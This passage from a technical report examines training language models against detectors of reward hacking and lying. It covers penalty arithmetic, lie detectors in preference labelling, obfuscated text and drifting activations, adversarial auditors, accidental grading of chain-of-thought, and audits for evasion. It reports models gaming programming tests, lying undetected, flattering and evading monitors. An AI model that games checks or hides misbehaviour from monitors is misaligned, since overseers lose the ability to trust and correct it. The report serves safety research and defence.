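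Screening can also fail quickly once hacks are common. Suppose 200 answers in a batch of 256 are hacks and the detector misses one in ten of them. Screening leaves 76 answers, including 20 hacks. If a fifth of the 56 honest attempts are correct, about 11 earn the full reward, so hacks make up nearly two thirds of the answers that training reinforces. The researchers saw this pattern in a run where screening removed more than half of each batch.

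Penalties failed in the way that the calculation for hard problems predicts. Each program earned 0.5 for correct formatting and 3 more for passing. In one run, the researchers had flipped 10% of the ground-truth labels, so hacks earned on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An unflagged failed attempt earned 0.5, so training favoured hacking on problems the model could not solve. A penalty of 4 instead of 3 would have cut the hack's average reward to −0.1.

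The less accurate detectors made the policies worse at programming. The LLM judge was right only about half the time during training. It caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks, so most of its errors were false alarms. At the same detector accuracy, programming performance was about 2.3 percentage points higher with screening than with the penalty. Developers therefore have to weigh better protection against some loss of programming skill.

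A detector's accuracy was a poor guide to whether it prevented hacking. The probe was right about 80% of the time during training with the penalty and prevented hacking in all three runs. The ground-truth detector with 10% of its labels flipped was right about 90% of the time, but the model learned to hack in one of three runs. Accuracy counts misses and false alarms equally, but only misses leave a hack with its full reward. The difference may also be due to chance. Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a hacking rate of 40% to 60%, and three successes in three runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% per run.

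In the runs that learned to hack, detector accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to end. This may be evasion, but a detector that misses many hacks also becomes less accurate simply because hacks become more common. There were too few of these runs to tell the two explanations apart.

### Lie detectors in preference learning

A detector can influence a policy without being part of the training loop, by helping to label the comparisons. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this with about 65,000 prompts, each with one truthful answer and one that contradicted information in the prompt. They trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for 5% of the examples and simulated labellers for the rest. The labellers valued an undetected lie at 2 points, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula,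 they would prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie to the truth 12% of the time, though the paper gives 5% for detected lies.

They then trained policies on these labels with two algorithms. GRPO needs a reward model and samples new answers from the policy during training. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the policy on the existing pairs without sampling from it. GPT-4o judged which of the resulting answers were lies.

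| Algorithm | Lies that the detector caught in labelling | Lies among the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the lying rate jumped to more than 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies. With DPO, it rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

The average reward for lying would not have predicted the jump. If the detector catches a share q of lies, the average lie is worth 2 × (1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q points, which is more than the truth's 1 point only if q is below one third. At q = 0.57, the average lie is worth 0.29 points, yet the policy lied almost all the time. Cundy and Gleave found that nearly all its answers scored below the detector's threshold, so most of its lies were worth close to 2 points. A developer who relies on the average detection rate can therefore be badly wrong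 about which behaviour training will favour. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO was safer because a policy that sees only one fixed pair per prompt gets little information about which lies escape detection.

The KL penalty mattered most for the weaker detector, which caught about 70% of lies. With that detector, a KL coefficient below 0.05 produced policies in which about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and the rate fell towards zero as the coefficient rose. The coefficient made much less difference when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

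Many of the lies that passed still had higher detector scores than truthful answers. The same probe with a lower threshold could have caught them, but with more false alarms. An auditor should therefore look at the whole distribution of scores after training, because many answers just under the threshold are a warning sign even when the flag rate is low.

The exact tipping point probably won't carry over to other settings, because the study used one dataset, simulated labellers and a starting model that already had training in honesty. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to have opposing effects, since probes tend to work better on them but their reward models may need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. In one of their tests, a more accurate reward model generally led to more lying at the same detection rate, because it was better at predicting which lies the detector would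 miss.

### Evasive text and drifting activations

In that study the labellers' preferences directly rewarded undetected lies, which makes evasion more likely than it might be in ordinary training. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, uses a more realistic setting. A model learns to program by reinforcement learning, and reward hacking arises without encouragement when the model writes the expected test results into its code. Training against a probe for deception can then end in three ways:

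- The policy stays honest.
- The policy writes deceptive text that the probe does not flag. The paper calls this an *obfuscated policy*.
- The policy writes deceptive text that the probe would once have flagged, but its internal activations have changed so that the probe no longer responds. The paper calls this *obfuscated activations*.

The changes in activations came from drift during reinforcement learning, and they appeared with or without a detector penalty. The penalty encouraged only evasive text. The paper's theoretical analysis predicts this for policy gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO.

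The gradient shows why. Write d(y) for the detector's output on an answer y, and suppose the detector reads the policy's own activations. A change in the weights can lower the average penalty by making flagged answers less likely, or by changing the activations that the same answer produces. The exact gradient of the average reward has a term for each:

average of [(r(y) − λ × d(y)) × ∇ log π(y)] − λ × average of ∇d(y)

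Policy gradient methods compute only the first term. They treat the score of each sampled answer as a fixed number and change how likely the answer is. The second term, which would push activations away from whatever the probe responds to, enters the update only if a developer calculates gradients through the probe. Developers who want the probe to stay informative should avoid doing this.

Drift is less alarming than deliberate evasion but damages a monitor just as much, and it can make a probe stop working even if the developer never penalised anything. An auditor can check for drift in two inexpensive ways. The first is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the starting model while that copy reads the policy's answers. If the probe responds there but not in the policy, the policy's activations have drifted. The second is to train a control policy without the penalty, which shows how much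 the probe would have deteriorated anyway. Cundy and Gleave always applied their detector to the original model's activations, so the evasion they found was in the text.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* also reports that training can produce honest policies when the KL penalty and the detector penalty are both large enough. This fits the calculations above. The detector penalty must be large enough to make ordinary hacks unprofitable, and the KL penalty limits how far training can multiply the rare hacks that the detector misses. The paper concludes that such probes are viable training signals for tasks prone to reward hacking.

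### Training the detector against a hacker

Optimising against a detector can find the cases it misses, so a developer can search for those cases first and train the detector on them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this by training two models against each other. The *Hacker* is a language model trained to write answers that a fixed reward model scores highly and the *Auditor* accepts as genuine. The Auditor is a small network that uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the chance that an answer is genuine. Its negative examples are Hacker answers that score above the preferred human-labelled answer but whose activations differ from the usual pattern separating good answers from bad ones. Its training also continues on up to 1,000 earlier answers that it had difficulty classifying,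 so that it can still detect old exploits.

After the contest, the researchers froze the Auditor and used it to gate the reward for an ordinary policy:

gated reward = r(x, y) × (Auditor's confidence)^γ

The researchers set γ to 2 for sycophancy and length and to 3 for programming. With γ = 2, an answer that the Auditor rates 90% likely to be genuine keeps 81% of its reward, and one rated 20% likely keeps 4%. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. "Retrained" means they used the Hacker's answers to retrain the reward model instead of gating it.

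| | Before reinforcement learning | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | Retrained | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 261 | 184 | 157 |
| Programs that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Problems solved at first attempt | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

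Gating removed most of the sycophancy that PPO had added and almost none of the helpfulness. The results for two other models were similar. But much of the benefit came from the Hacker's answers. Retraining the reward model on them achieved nearly four fifths of gating's reduction in sycophancy and almost two thirds of its reduction in test gaming, so a developer who can't gate the reward would still gain from running the search. The gated policy also still gamed the programming tests nearly five times as often as the model did before reinforcement learning.

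It is hard to tell how good the Auditor was because the published figures conflict. For sycophancy, Beigi and colleagues report that it wrongly rejected 6.8% of genuine answers and missed 8.6% of exploits. A classifier with those error rates must have an AUROC of at least 0.932 × 0.914, or about 0.85, but the paper reports 0.82. The figures for length and programming conflict in the same way. The error rates presumably come from an easier set of answers, so the reported AUROCs are the safer guide.

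The Auditor also had trouble detecting kinds of exploit it was not trained on. When it was trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the other way round, it reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from programming gave only 0.55 to 0.62, little better than guessing. An Auditor trained on sycophancy still reduced the share of programs that gamed their tests from 61.3% to 48.2%. The Hacker's behavior transferred more readily. A Hacker trained only to game programming tests also became more sycophantic, with a rate of 58.7% compared with 36.2% for its starting model.

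Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor can safely stay frozen while the policy trains, because it has already faced an opponent under more pressure to evade it than the policy is. Their results support this for the three failures they tested, since other measures, such as hidden programming tests, also improved. They acknowledge that the method needs access to the reward model's activations and does not address faults in the preference data. For example, if labellers preferred flattery, a flattering answer would match the pattern of a good one.

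### Whether to keep a detector out of training

Some researchers would rather not train against detectors at all. The blog post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues for this with a hypothetical example. A developer has a list of training methods, each with a 10% chance of producing an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make it pass.

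If the developer adds the test to the training objective, every model will pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%. Suppose the developer instead applies the test only after training, discards any model that fails and tries another method. Of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned would pass, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. The post concludes that a detector can be used to select between finished models, but that training against it makes its results uninformative.

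The post acknowledges that the gain depends on how common aligned models are and how much more likely they are to pass. If only 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned to 2%. A commenter adds that the methods on the list probably succeed or fail together. Suppose, for example, that the problem is equally likely to be tractable, in which case each method works 20% of the time, or intractable, in which case none works. Retrying until a model passes then gives an aligned model only about 35% of the time, because in the intractable case a misaligned model eventually passes by luck. If the first ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the chance that it is aligned is about 19%. A developer who uses a detector this way should therefore report how many models failed before one passed.

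*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, rejects the sharp division between training and testing measures. Almost anything in a training objective is correlated with alignment to some degree, so developers already train on imperfect measures of it. The reply argues that some measures are best held in reserve and others used in training, and that the choice affects how well developers can measure alignment afterwards and what retraining costs.

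Cundy and Gleave consider it safest to use a lie detector in labelling when the detector catches more than 90% of lies on relevant material, the training algorithm does little exploration, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to an honest model, and separate monitors check for evasion. Their results show that the post's claim that training against a detector is "doomed" is too strong. But these conditions are hard to meet. Cundy and Gleave note that recent training of reasoning models uses ever smaller KL penalties, and such training relies on exploration.

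The evidence suggests that a detector that catches nearly everything can be worth training on, as long as another is kept out of training. The held-out detector is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first, because otherwise a policy that learns to evade the first will also evade the second. Researchers could measure this on AuditBench, the collection of models with planted behaviours, by training against one detection method and checking how much worse the others become at finding the behaviours that remain.

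Developers already apply this principle to reasoning traces, or *chains of thought* (CoT). Monitors can read these traces for signs of cheating, and OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes a policy of not grading them directly during reinforcement learning. Rewarding reasoning that looks good could teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts while it misbehaves, which OpenAI says it has observed in earlier work.

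Keeping to the policy has proved difficult. An automated check showed that graders had seen the chain of thought in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear drop in how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions (monitorability), but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists several similar incidents at Anthropic. The most recent exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

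Redwood Research, a safety research group, also assessed OpenAI's evidence before publication, in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. It largely agreed with the company's conclusions, but showed that the measurements could miss a rare effect. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a worrying goal in one in 1,000 of those, and the grader marked it down each time, this would affect only about 15 in every million training episodes. That is too few to change the grader's average scores visibly, but in a run of a million episodes it might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. The review puts the chance that training suppressed this kind of evidence at perhaps 3%. It also warns that training on final answers alone can change the chain of thought, so hiding the reasoning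 from graders does not fully protect it.

OpenAI now treats such checks as part of a wider process. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

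### The test for evasion

After training with a detector, a low flag rate can mean that the policy has stopped misbehaving or that the detector no longer catches it. The detector's own output can't distinguish between these, so the auditor needs a second detector and human reviewers, both kept out of training, including the choice of penalty or checkpoint.

Suppose the appliance company trains its chatbot with a penalty for falsely claiming to have passed on a report of danger. Before training, the detector flagged 90% of false claims and 5% of honest answers. After training, it flags 6% of the chatbot's answers to such reports. If its error rates have not changed, the share of false claims is

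(share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate) = (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 1%

The second detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, and it flags 19% of the same answers. The formula gives an estimate of about 19%. The two estimates can't both be right, so at least one detector's error rates must have changed during training.

Human review can show whether the model is evading the detector. Reviewers compare a random sample of 400 answers with the company's records of which reports reached a person. They find 72 false claims, or 18%, of which the training detector flagged only 6, so its recall has fallen from 90% to about 8%. The sample has to include unflagged answers because reviewing only the flagged ones would have missed the other 66 false claims.

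The auditor should give the same prompts to a control policy trained without the penalty and have people review its answers in the same way. Two figures then describe the result:

| Confirmed failures, compared with the control | Share of them that the training detector flags | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Far fewer | Unchanged | The penalty worked |
| Far fewer | Much lower | The penalty worked in part, and what remains is harder to detect |
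| About as many | Unchanged | The penalty was too small |
| About as many | Much lower | The policy evades the detector, or the activations have drifted |

Running the training detector on a frozen copy of the starting model helps distinguish between the two explanations in the last row. Estimating recall for the second column requires a reasonable number of confirmed failures. If only 1% of answers are false claims, a sample of 400 will contain about four, which is too few. The auditor can then have people review everything the second detector flags, in addition to the random sample, though this will still miss failures that neither detector detects.

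The second detector should differ from the first as much as possible. If the training detector was a probe, the second could be an LLM judge that reads the text and is built from different examples. A team outside the training group should run it. Because outcomes vary widely between training runs, the auditor should repeat the test on several policies trained with different random seeds. The auditor should also track features the penalty did not target, since a detector penalty can cause bias substitution just as a length penalty can.

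If the test finds evasion, it is safer to go back to a checkpoint from before the first detector's recall fell, change the penalty or retrain that detector on the failures the reviewers confirmed, and train again. Adding the second detector to the reward and continuing training would leave the developers without an independent detector, and training would start from a policy that already evades the first. The policy retrained from the checkpoint needs its own test, with fresh prompts and, if the second detector's results guided the changes, a detector that nobody has used yet.
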